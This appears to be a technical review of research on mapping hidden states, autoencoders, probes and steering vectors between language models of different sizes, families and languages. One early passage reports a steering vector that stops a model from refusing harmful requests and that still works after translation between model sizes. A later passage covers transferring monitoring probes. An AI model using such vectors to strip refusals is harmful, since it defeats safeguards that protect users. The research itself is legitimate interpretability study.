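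The test could hardly have succeeded, because it assumes that both dictionaries list their features in the same order, and separately trained autoencoders number features arbitrarily. The result from Bello and colleagues is therefore no evidence for or against the hypothesis. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) avoids the ordering problem by pairing features that are active on the same tokens. With this method, the dictionaries for an older 2B Gemma model and its instruction-tuned version had a similarity of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.008 for random pairs.

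Their steering experiments are more informative. They fitted an affine map from the 2B model to the 9B model on ten million tokens of general text. They used layer 20 in both, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% through the larger, although they recommend layers at similar relative depth. To make a steering vector, they averaged a model's hidden states over prompts that show some behaviour and subtracted the average over prompts that don't. They then translated the vector as Av + p. The offset p should be left out, because it cancels when one hidden state is subtracted from another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore drops it for steering vectors, and moves probes by a separate rule that uses the transpose of the reverse map.

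Even so, the translated vectors worked. Bello and colleagues tested a steering vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. In each model, it had much the same effect whether they computed it there or translated it from the other size, though each point on their curves averages only 15 responses. They also steered the 9B model on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as narcissism, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. For each trait, the average correlation between its preferences under its own vector and under the translated one was between 0.73 and 0.98.

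These correlations are hard to interpret without a control. They compare answers to the same questions, and a question the unsteered model answers with a firm "yes" will tend to get a "yes" under any mild steering. With no steering, the correlation would be exactly 1. A translated random vector would have shown how much of the agreement comes from the map, but Bello and colleagues don't report one.

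In another experiment relevant to the lost features, they fitted a second map from the feature strengths computed by the 2B model's autoencoder instead of from its hidden states. Steering towards capital letters, dogs and French worked better with this map. The autoencoder adds no information to the hidden state, but it sets weak strengths to zero, and this nonlinear step can separate features whose directions partly overlap. The improvement may also come from the second map having more parameters.

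### Moving whole hidden states between sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested affine maps more thoroughly, on pairs from three families. They trained two maps at once, "up" from the small model's states s to the large model's states l and "down" in the other direction, by minimising

‖up(s) − l‖² + ‖down(l) − s‖² + ‖down(up(s)) − s‖² + ‖up(down(l)) − l‖².

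The last two terms train each map to undo the other. For each layer of the small model, Chen and colleagues chose the layer of the large model with the highest linear correlation to it. The anchors were tokens from 180,000 web documents.

They then stitched each pair together in both directions. The table gives the next-token loss. An increase of 0.69 means that the probability of the correct token halves on average.

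| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small into large | Large into small | Large, down and up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Translating from the large model to the small one degrades performance less than translating the other way in all three pairs, measured against the model that finishes the computation, as the derivation predicts. The difference is large for Gemma (0.21 against 0.92) and tiny for GPT-2 (0.28 against 0.31). But none of the joined models beats the small model on its own, which counts against Bello and colleagues' suggestion to save computation by running a small model's early layers and a large model's later ones.

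The last column helps explain why translating up raises the loss so much. Squeezing the 9B model's states into the 2B model's 2,304 dimensions and back raises the loss by only 0.30, so a space of that width can hold most of what the later layers need. Starting from the 2B model's own states raises it three times as much. Most of that increase therefore comes from information the small model hasn't computed, or has stored in a form that a linear map can't extract, rather than from its narrower hidden states.

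### Moving autoencoders, probes and steering vectors

The same maps can move a sparse autoencoder from the small model to the large one. One map translates the large model's state into the small model's space, the autoencoder is applied there, and the other map translates the result back. Because the maps are affine, they can be absorbed into the encoder and decoder, which gives a new autoencoder for the large model without any training.

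The new autoencoders reconstructed hidden states poorly. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 in the small model to 0.42 in the large one for Gemma, and from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because a translated autoencoder can use only as many dimensions as the small model has. That can't be the main reason in GPT-2, because translating the large model's states to the small model and back raises the loss by only 0.04, while also passing them through the small model's autoencoder raises it by 0.96. More likely, the translated states hold information in directions that the small model rarely uses, which its autoencoder never learned to reconstruct.

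Translated autoencoders are a good starting point for training. An autoencoder for Pythia 160M needed 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance when it started from a translated autoencoder instead of random weights. Fitting the maps took only about 1% as much computation as a full training run. Translation saves computation only if the small model's autoencoder already exists. Training that autoencoder takes about two thirds as much computation as training the large one, so training the large one directly takes less computation if it is the only one needed.

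On eight classification tasks, probes trained on Pythia 70M were about as accurate on states translated from Pythia 160M as probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features also transferred well, except on tasks about programming languages and human languages, where they needed retraining.

Chen and colleagues computed steering vectors that make Gemma answer English prompts in another language. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language for five of the 20 languages.

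| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Average of all 20 | 32% | 22% | 54% | 29% |

The averages combine very different results across languages. In French, the 9B model's own vector hardly works but the translated one does, so a translated vector can outperform the model's own. In Greek, both models have a vector that works, but the map fails to turn the 2B model's vector into a useful one for the 9B model. Transfer was better for languages that are more common in the web text used to fit the maps, which suggests that the maps had too few Greek and Czech anchors. It is unclear whether an affine map fitted on more of them would succeed.

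In Chen and colleagues' weakest result, vectors for following formatting instructions transferred poorly between the chat versions of the two Gemma models, especially from small to large. They suspect a similar cause. The vectors come from the end of a prompt, near the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, and the text used to fit the translation contained no such tokens.

They also tested which kinds of features transfer well. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. Features that were active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, were classed as structural, and the rest as semantic. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. This fits the idea that a larger model uses its extra capacity to represent more specific meanings,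 though the division into structural and semantic features was rough.

### Across a hundredfold difference in size

Bello and colleagues wondered whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, has since moved a steering vector from Qwen3-1.7B to models of the same family with up to 235 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. The vector makes a model check its reasoning less often, so it reaches an answer in fewer tokens. Vitenko translated the vector with ridge regression and tuned its strength separately for each model.

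On 400 mathematics problems, the vector reduced token use by 30% in the 1.7B model, and its translated versions reduced it by 32% in the 8B model, 30% in the 30B model and 35% in the 235B model. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in the three larger models. Random vectors sent through the same maps made answers 4–7% longer, so the reduction depends on the vector's direction, not on the map. The multiple-choice experiment lacked this control. A second vector, which Vitenko computed by averaging hidden states in the usual way, was less effective after translation. It reduced token use in the 8B model by 27% when computed there and by 22% when translated from the 1.7B model.

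For a steering vector to be useful, the map needs to get only one direction roughly right. Vitenko also translated whole hidden states down to the 1.7B model and back, which preserved 58% of the variance for the 8B model and 69% for the 30B model. Vitenko then used a tool trained on the 1.7B model to describe translated states from the larger models in text. At points where a larger model was more likely than the small one to start doubting its work, the descriptions reflected the difference only faintly, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. They mostly described the text that both models had read. So the translation preserves what the models have in common much better than what is specific to the larger one.

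In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that steering typically produced larger gains from small to large models than from large to small, the opposite of the pattern in the stitching losses. The two results are compatible because steering draws out abilities that the target model already has, and a larger model has more of them. In one experiment, they measured how the final stages of training changed the hidden states of a 4B Qwen3 model, and translated that change with a linear map restricted to a few dimensions. Adding the translated change to a 14B model that had not gone through those stages raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for the fully trained 14B model.

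### One family compared with two

Measuring how much the shared tokenizer and data matter requires a comparison with models from different families, which none of these experiments includes. An independent researcher made such a comparison in 2026 with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, fitting the maps on 10,000 general texts. The researcher trained a linear classifier to predict the next token from one model's hidden states, then applied it to states translated from another model.

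| | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, translated states | 58.9% | 4.9% |
| Next token, ceiling | 63.4% | 10.3% |
| Sports news or other news, translated states | 97% | 71% |
| Highest CKA between layers | 0.91 | 0.22 |

Within the Llama family, translation reaches 93% of its ceiling, which is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the 3B model's own states. Between Gemma and Qwen, translation reaches less than half of its ceiling, which in this case is a measure of how often the two models' predictions agree. Across families, the news classifier scores above the 50% expected from guessing but far below its score within a family.

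But the next-token comparison exaggerates the difference. Classifiers trained and tested on a single model were right 66.8% of the time for Gemma and 75.3% for Qwen. On the same questions, they would have agreed at least 42% of the time. A ceiling of 10.3% suggests that the questions differed, probably because the two tokenizers split the text at different places. A poor score could therefore result from mismatched anchors as much as from unrelated hidden states.

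The two Llama models are not independent. Meta made both by cutting down the same 8-billion-parameter model and training them further, and this common origin may account for much of the match. The Pythia and GPT-2 pairs that Chen and colleagues used don't share an origin in this way. The Llama study was also the researcher's first in the field, and it tested translation on only one pair within a family and one across families.

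Other evidence suggests that family matters less for simple properties. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved monitoring probes between many pairs of models. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 84.9 on average within a family and 80.8 across families, and the choice of source and target model mattered more than whether the two were from the same family. For harder cases, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) mainly used nonlinear maps.

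## Language models trained on different languages

A model trained only on English and a model trained only on German share no training text, and their tokenizers differ. Researchers therefore can't match the models' hidden states token by token, as Chen and colleagues did within the Gemma family, and have to use translations as anchors instead. They have fitted linear maps between languages this way since 2013, at first between word vectors rather than hidden states.

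### Word vectors and the first linear maps

Before transformers, many systems represented each word by one fixed vector, which a small network learned by predicting words from their neighbours. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained such vectors separately for English, Spanish and Czech. In plots, the words for numbers and animals were arranged similarly in English and Spanish. So they took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language, translated them with Google Translate, and used least squares to fit a matrix that maps each word's vector to its translation's vector. To translate another word, they multiplied its vector by the matrix and took the word with the nearest vector in the other language.

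On the next 1,000 words, the nearest word was the right translation 33% of the time from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech, with synonyms counted as errors. Choosing the word with the most similar spelling was right 13% and 5% of the time. Training on several billion words instead of a few hundred million raised the Spanish figure to 53%. Accuracy on rare words depended even more on the amount of text. For words ranked between 15,000 and 19,000 by frequency, the right translation was among the five nearest words about 60% of the time with the large corpora and 25% with the small ones.

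Other researchers soon got better results by scaling all vectors to length 1 and allowing only orthogonal maps. *Loss in Translation* (Joulin, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) compared orthogonal maps with unrestricted least squares on English paired with five other languages, in both directions. Orthogonal maps averaged 66.8% and least squares 61.5%. Most of that difference comes from Chinese to English, where the orthogonal map reached 36.7% and least squares 4.0%. In the other nine directions, the orthogonal map led by about 2.3 points on average.

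### Distant languages and small corpora

An orthogonal map can succeed only if the two sets of vectors have nearly the same shape. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested this by linking frequent English nouns to their nearest neighbours, doing the same for their Spanish translations, and checking whether the two networks of links matched. The networks matched in only one of ten samples. The test is very strict, since a tiny shift can change which word is nearest, and English–Spanish maps work well even though the networks usually don't match.

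Accuracy is more informative. A method that used no paired data found almost no correct translations from English into Estonian, Finnish or Greek. Søgaard and colleagues then used words spelled the same in both languages as anchors, and the middle column below shows their results. The last column comes from Joulin and colleagues, who tested orthogonal maps that other researchers had fitted on bilingual dictionaries.

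| Language paired with English | Anchors: identical spellings | Anchors: dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| Hungarian | 46.6% | 64.9% |
| Greek | 43.0% | 58.5% |
| Estonian | 31.5% | 45.7% |
| Finnish | 28.0% | 59.5% |

The two columns use different word vectors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that poor anchors caused much of the trouble with Finnish. They can't be the whole explanation, because Estonian is still 38 points behind Spanish with a dictionary.

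Distant languages often have less training text as well, and Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, tried to separate the two causes. To remove language distance, they first mapped English vectors trained on part of the English Wikipedia to English vectors trained on all of it. Every word should map to itself. This worked perfectly for frequent words only when the part had at least about one million sentences. Rarer words needed about five million, which is more than most small languages have in their Wikipedias.

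They then cut the Spanish Wikipedia to the size of smaller ones. Their score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct translation, so a perfect score is 1. With about 400,000 words, the size of the Quechua sample, the Spanish score fell from 0.572 to 0.037, slightly below Quechua's 0.054. At that size, the shortage of text is enough to explain the failure.

The comparison with Basque, which is unrelated to Spanish but spoken in the same region, is less clear.

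| Text used | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Equal amounts | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Equal amounts, matching topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| The same, with words reduced to dictionary forms | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

Vulić and colleagues conclude that most of the variation between language pairs comes from the amount of text and the training conditions. But for Basque, equalising the amount of text removes only 0.04 of the gap. Most of the reduction comes from removing word endings, which makes Spanish worse without improving Basque. Grammar therefore seems to matter for this pair, and a gap of 0.129 remains after word endings are removed.

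### Nine models, nine languages

Word vectors come from shallow networks and ignore context, so these results may not carry over to hidden states. In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested transformers in the same way. They used the English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese models from Goldfish, a set of small models each trained on one language. Each model has 125 million parameters, 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states, and was trained on about 1,000 MB of text. The models share an architecture but have different vocabularies and training texts.

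The eight non-English corpora contain too little English to explain the similarity between the models. A language identifier run on 5,000 lines from each detected at most 0.1% English, or about 1 MB per model.

A sentence and its translation have different numbers of tokens in a different order, so Zhou and colleagues gave each sentence one vector. They averaged the hidden states of its tokens, with more weight on later tokens, which have more of the sentence as context. They compared a rotation (strictly, any orthogonal map), an affine map fitted by ridge regression, and a network with one hidden layer. For each of the 36 language pairs, they fitted all three on 80% of about 5,000 translated sentences. The table gives averages for the last layer.

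| Map | Retrieval among test sentences | Retrieval among all sentences | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 |
| Small network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 |

For all 36 pairs, the rotation retrieved better than the affine map in searches over all sentences, but it had higher error. The small network was slightly worse than the affine map on all three measures, so nonlinearity did not help with this many anchors.

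Averaging over sentences probably makes the task easier. When Zhou and colleagues compared aligned words instead, CKA averaged 0.36 across their datasets, against 0.76 for sentences. Pairing words at random gave 0.03, so the similarity between aligned words is real but much weaker than between sentences.

Retrieval was best in the middle of the network. From English to French it reached 98.1% at layer 8 among all sentences, and even from English to Arabic it reached 92.2%. However, experiments that read one model's states through another's output head suggest that middle layers translate less well than other layers.

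### How a larger error can give better retrieval

Least squares lowers the average error partly by moving the translations of different sentences closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart.

In an invented example, the hidden states of two models vary along the same 301 directions. One direction has variance 20 and reflects, say, the general topic of a sentence, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two models. The other 300 directions reflect details, and each has variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.4. The best orthogonal map leaves the source vector unchanged because the directions already match. Least squares multiplies the component along each direction by that direction's correlation, so it shrinks the details most.

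| | Rotation | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 364 | 256 |
| Typical lead of the true partner over wrong sentences, in standard deviations | 5.2 | 3.3 |

The lead is measured with dot products, which rank sentences almost as angles do when their vectors have similar lengths. Among 1,000 wrong sentences, the best one typically scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The true partner scores well above that under the rotation, but almost the same under least squares. Least squares shrinks all 300 details, which are unreliable individually but together identify a sentence. The topic direction then dominates the score, and many sentences share a topic.

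This fits the hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues that uneven rescaling distorts angles. They searched by angle, and shortening a vector doesn't change its angle, so only uneven shrinking, as in the example, can explain their result. An older explanation, that least squares shortens its predictions, applies to searches by ordinary distance. Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, prove that on the anchors, the variance of the mapped vectors along their main axis can't exceed that of the targets. In a search by distance, short vectors tend to have the same few neighbours, the targets closest to the origin. These targets are called hubs because they turn up as the answer to many different queries.

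The number of anchor sentences may also matter. An affine map between these models has 769 parameters per target coordinate, fitted from about 4,000 sentences. More sentences would probably help the affine map more than the rotation, which has about half as many free parameters.

An unrestricted matrix loses its disadvantage against a rotation when it is fitted for the task on which it is judged, so the rotation's advantage does not show that the true relation between the models is a rotation. Joulin and colleagues fitted maps between word vectors with a loss designed for retrieval, which rewards similarity between a translated word and its partner and penalises similarity to the ten nearest other words. With this loss, an unrestricted matrix averaged 71.0%, compared with 66.8% for the rotation and 70.2% for a matrix prevented from lengthening any vector. Part of that gain comes from extra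 data, since the loss also used words without known translations as wrong answers. When they left those words out, the unrestricted matrix averaged 72.4% from English into Spanish, French, German and Russian, compared with 71.9% for the rotation and 69.2% for least squares. Nobody has yet repeated this with the Goldfish models.

### What the rotation leaves out

The rotation's error is large even where retrieval works well. At layer 8, the rotation finds the right French sentence for an English one 98% of the time, but across four target languages, the difference between the translated and true vectors has 79–93% of the norm of the true vectors. The squared error is therefore 62–86% of the target's squared norm, so an engineer who looked only at R² would probably reject the map.

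Zhou and colleagues broke the error down by direction. The target vectors effectively occupy only 43–67 of the 768 dimensions, while the error is spread over 147–246. About 90% of the error is outside the ten directions in which the target varies most, and about 70% is outside the top 50. The two models therefore agree best along their main directions and differ slightly along very many others. The same is true in the invented example, where a rotation beats least squares at retrieval.

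Zhou and colleagues suggest that the error has little practical effect because it lies in directions that the target model "does not read", but their analysis doesn't establish this. It measures how much the hidden states vary in each direction, not how much the later layers use it, and Csiszárik and colleagues found in image networks that a direction's variance is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. Much of the error is also linearly predictable, since Zhou and colleagues' affine map removes 36% of the rotation's squared error on sentences it was not fitted on. This counts against their claim that the error has no compact structure for a more flexible map to fit, although predicting the error doesn't improve retrieval by angle.

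### Putting an English state into a German model

Zhou and colleagues use a patching experiment to test whether the target model can use rotated states. Suppose the English model is given "The capital of France is" and the German model is given the German for "The capital of Japan is". They save the English model's states at the last token of "France", then replace the German model's states at "Japan" with rotated versions of them, from some starting layer to the end of the network. They reuse the rotations fitted on whole sentences, without adjusting them for the new task. If the translation works, the German model should become more likely to predict Paris.

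With 30 countries there are 870 ordered pairs. They ran the test from English into French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese.

| State inserted | Share of pairs in which the new capital gains probability |
|---|---|
| The target model's own state for the other country | 76–98% |
| Rotated English state | 66–85% |
| Random vector with the English states' mean and covariance | about 50% |
| English state without rotation | below 50% |

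The rotated states recover most of the effect of the model's own states, which is impressive for a map fitted on sentence averages and then applied to single tokens. But the measure of success is generous, because any increase in the probability of the new capital counts, even if the old one remains more likely. So the figures don't mean that the German model answers "Paris" 85% of the time.

The choice of starting layer also inflates the result. For each language, Zhou and colleagues tried layers 1 to 8 and reported the one that best separated the rotation from the controls, choosing it on the same pairs they used for the reported scores. For German, they also ran the test with the starting layer fixed at 2. The rotation then scored 79.7% instead of 85%, while the ceiling hardly changed, at 97.6%. They report no such check for the other four languages.

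The fixed-layer test covered six further kinds of fact. The table gives the four with the most pairs.

| Fact | Own state | Rotated English state | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City and country | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Landmark and city | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Country and continent | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |

In the last row, a random vector raises the probability of the new continent in only 5.3% of cases, so the rotation's 53.3% is a large effect. This shows that 50% is not a reliable baseline. The rotation also beat the random vector on the three smaller sets, about authors, composers and inventors, but the margins are uncertain because each set has only 56 to 132 pairs.

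Neither the random vector nor the unrotated state passes through the rotation, so neither resembles a normal hidden state of the German model. A further control, using a rotated state for a third country, would have shown how much of the gain is specific to France and how much comes from inserting any plausible country.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the affine map but left it out of the main results. It raised the probabilities of both capitals, and often raised the old one's more. They attribute this to the map making the inserted states too long. A least-squares map tends to shorten vectors like those it was fitted on, but this one was fitted on sentence averages, and an unrestricted matrix can lengthen inputs as different from those as a single token's state. A rotation can't change a vector's length, which makes it safer on inputs unlike those it was fitted on. However, they don't report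 whether the rotation raises the new capital's probability more than the old one's.

### More data, closer languages, larger models

There are also Goldfish models trained on 5, 10 and 100 MB of text. CKA between languages rose at every step from 5 to 1,000 MB, for both sentences and aligned words. The 5 and 10 MB models have only 39 million parameters, so the step from 10 to 100 MB also increases model size, but the other two steps change only the amount of data. The rise in CKA with more data agrees with what Vulić and colleagues found for word vectors. Zhou and colleagues fitted maps only for the 1,000 MB models, and CKA doesn't test a map, so it is uncertain how much worse translation would be between models trained on less text.

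Models trained on more similar languages were more similar to each other. On one set of translated sentences, CKA was 0.86 for English and French and 0.76 for Arabic and Hindi, while shuffling the sentences reduced it to about 0.24 for both pairs. Across the 36 pairs, difference in syntax was the best single predictor of CKA (rank correlation −0.64). Pairs whose models predicted text less well also tended to have lower CKA (−0.43). CKA varied fairly little between pairs, and even the most distant pairs were far above the shuffled baseline. English paired with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic gave values of about 0.8, but again no map was fitted.

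All Goldfish models have the same design, which might explain some of the similarity. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups: Pythia for English, a Chinese model with the same design as Pythia, Tucano for Portuguese, Bielik for Polish and Minerva for Italian. Average CKA was 0.71 for translated sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones. For translated sentences, CKA ranged from 0.61 between the Chinese and Polish models to 0.84 between the English and Portuguese models. These results make shared design an unlikely explanation for the similarity. They are weaker evidence for affine translation between hidden states, because the researchers fitted no maps and did no patching with these larger models.

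The middle layers were less similar when the models had different architectures. Goldfish and Pythia models trained on the same language had high CKA at the first and last layers but lower CKA in between. The excellent mid-layer retrieval among Goldfish models may therefore depend partly on their shared architecture.

### A model that had not learned grammar

If more training makes models easier to align, a model that has failed to learn its language should align badly even after long training. Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, report one such case. They trained a French model with 125 million parameters on 92 million words, for a competition on learning from about as much language as a child might hear. When tested on pairs of sentences, the model chose the grammatical one 86% of the time. They then fitted a rotation from its token embedding table to those of two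 English models. One was GPT-2, and the other had the same architecture as the French model and was trained on 6.5 billion tokens of English, but never scored above chance on tests of English grammar.

The rotation found the right English word 68.8% of the time for GPT-2 and 25.0% for the failed model, compared with 11.5% for a random rotation. Wasserman and Beauchemin conclude that alignment depends on the grammar a model has acquired, not on how long it has trained.

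A single failed model can't establish that, and the test is small. They fitted the rotation on 194 word pairs and tested it on 48, drawn from a list of 73 basic words and their inflected forms, so many test words are probably other forms of words used in the fitting. The two scores also may not be comparable. The reported chance level of 3.8% implies 26 candidates, but the failed model's results are exact fractions of 48, which suggests a larger pool and therefore harder retrieval. The failed model's vectors may also be poor for reasons unrelated to grammar. Vulić and colleagues found that undertrained English vectors don't map well even onto English.

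## One language model's states read by another's output head

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem of different tokenizers by averaging each sentence's hidden states into one vector. But a sentence average can't be used to generate text, because a language model predicts each next token from its hidden state at the current token. To apply one model's output head to another model's states, researchers have to fit a map on the states of single tokens, and the two models may split the text into different tokens.

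### Pairing the states of models with different tokenizers

If one tokenizer keeps the year "1989" as a single token and another splits it into "198" and "9", one model has one hidden state for the year and the other has two. Pairing states by token count then misaligns them from that point on. The states also reflect different amounts of text, because a language model's state at a token depends only on the text up to and including that token. The state at "198" is computed without the last digit and mostly predicts another digit, while the state at "1989" predicts whatever tends to follow a year.

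*Secure Linear Alignment of Large Language Models* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) matches tokens by character offset, pairing each token of one model with the other model's first token that ends at the same character or later. Suppose one model keeps "1989" whole and the other splits it into "198" and "9". Going through the first model's tokens pairs "1989" with "9", at which point both models have read the same four digits. Going through the second model's tokens pairs both "198" and "9" with "1989", because the first model has no token that ends at the third digit. The map then has to send two very different states to the same vector. The paper describes the procedure once over the target's tokens and once over the source's, so the bad pairs could arise on either side.

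Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, match windows of decoded text instead. If one window contains "1989" and the other "198", their algorithm adds the next token, "9", to the shorter one so that the texts match. It then keeps only the state at the last token of each window, "1989" and "9", and discards the state at "198", which has no counterpart. Of 1,000 texts, the procedure failed on eight with one pair of models and nine with another, mostly chats containing emoji, curly quotation marks or similar characters.

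*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended this to the tokenizers of four models: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. In English web text, 93% of its four million windows contained exactly one token from each model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) takes states only at characters where every tokenizer ends a token. This simpler rule has much the same effect, and in the example it also leaves "1989" and "9".

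### Classifiers on translated text vectors

Gorbett and Jana want to let a company classify a client's text without seeing it. The client translates its own model's vector for the text into the company's space and encrypts the result, and the company applies its classifier to the encrypted numbers. Computing on encrypted numbers is slow for a whole neural network but takes less than a second for a linear classifier.

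Their first test needs no token matching because it uses embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They fitted an affine map on the texts used to train the target's linear classifier, then, like Maiorca and colleagues, applied that frozen classifier to the translated vectors. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point on news topics (AG News) and encyclopedia categories (DBpedia), and by up to six on question types (TREC). On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by eight or nine points for two of the five model pairs.

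The map preserved the classifier's confidence less reliably. Gorbett and Jana tested whether low confidence could reveal unfamiliar kinds of text. When a classifier of question types was given news text, the detection score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.954 to 0.802 for one pair of models and rose from 0.738 to 0.916 for another. Changes this large in both directions mean that a user would have to reset any confidence threshold, although Gorbett and Jana describe the performance as competitive.

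They then fitted the maps on Wikipedia articles and film reviews instead of the task's own texts. The table averages results over three pairs of embedding models. It leaves out MNLI, where the paper gives conflicting scores for the same target classifier.

| Task | Target's own vectors | Map from task texts | Map from unrelated texts | Unrelated texts plus 128 task texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 96% | 95% | 61% | 84% |
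| DBpedia | 99% | 99% | 67% | 95% |
| AG News | 93% | 92% | 79% | 89% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between the models is largely independent of the task. Maps fitted on unrelated text score far above chance, which is 25% or less on these tasks, so they capture something general. But if the relation were exactly affine, the choice of anchor texts wouldn't matter, provided they varied in every direction. Here, using unrelated anchors lowers scores by 13 to 35 points. Least squares fits best in the directions that vary most among the anchors, and Wikipedia and film reviews contain few short questions like those in TREC. Chen and colleagues' steering vectors for Greek and Czech probably failed for a similar reason. 128 texts from the task are enough to recover most of the loss, and they don't need labels.

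### Multiple-choice questions

Gorbett and Jana fitted a ridge map from a source language model's final hidden states to a target model's, using 4,000 training examples. The source model processes the prompt, the map translates its last hidden state, and the target's frozen output head predicts the next token. None of the target's other layers are used.

They first tried 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, with five pairs of models in both directions.

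| Source → target | Source alone | Target alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → Llama 3 8B | 70 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama 3 8B → Qwen2.5 7B | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Llama 3.2 1B | 70 | 42 | 69 |
| Llama 3.2 1B → Qwen2.5 7B | 42 | 70 | 28 |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.2 1B | 58 | 42 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 1B → Llama 3 8B | 42 | 58 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Gemma 3 270M | 70 | 22 | 68 |
| Gemma 3 270M → Qwen2.5 7B | 22 | 70 | 21 |
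| Llama 3 8B → Gemma 3 270M | 58 | 22 | 49 |
| Gemma 3 270M → Llama 3 8B | 22 | 58 | 20 |

Gorbett and Jana emphasise that mapping from a stronger model to a weaker one preserves accuracy, while the reverse degrades it substantially. Much of this asymmetry comes from comparing the joined models with the target. The source processes the input and does all the reasoning, so its own score is the natural ceiling. From weak to strong, the joined models score on average 35 points below the target but only 7 below the source. From strong to weak, they score 3 points below the source. Gemma 270M scores below the 25% expected from guessing even on its own, so it has no above-chance accuracy to lose in translation.

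Some asymmetry remains, especially for Llama 1B into Qwen, which loses 14 of its 42 points. But the five pairs combine only four models, and with 100 questions each score has a standard error of four to five points. In a later experiment in the same paper, Qwen 7B into Llama 8B scores 70 instead of 68, and Llama 8B into Qwen 7B scores 58 instead of 48. Both new scores equal the source model's own, so the asymmetry disappears for this pair. The later maps were all fitted on MMLU questions, whereas the earlier ones may have been fitted on either MMLU or Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. That or a different sample of questions could explain the change in scores.

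The task is also easy for a map because it only has to preserve which of four letters the source model ranks highest, and every tokenizer has a token for each letter. This is why Gemma 270M's output head can decode Qwen's answers with 68% accuracy, although the two models have very different tokenizers and Gemma could not answer the questions itself.

### Writing whole answers

Generating free text is harder, because the joined model has to produce up to 128 tokens and each mistake becomes part of the source model's later input. Gorbett and Jana tested 34 pairs of models on 100 Alpaca instructions and had two language models grade the answers from 1 to 10.

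| Source → target | Exact token match | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 14B | 1.00 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 4.5 |
| Mistral Nemo → Apertus 8B | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Nemo → Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Nemo → Qwen2.5 14B | 0.67 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → Mistral Nemo | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Nemo → Mistral 7B | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Nemo → Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 1.8 |
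| Llama 3.2 1B → Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 270M → Gemma 3 27B | 1.00 | 1.1 |

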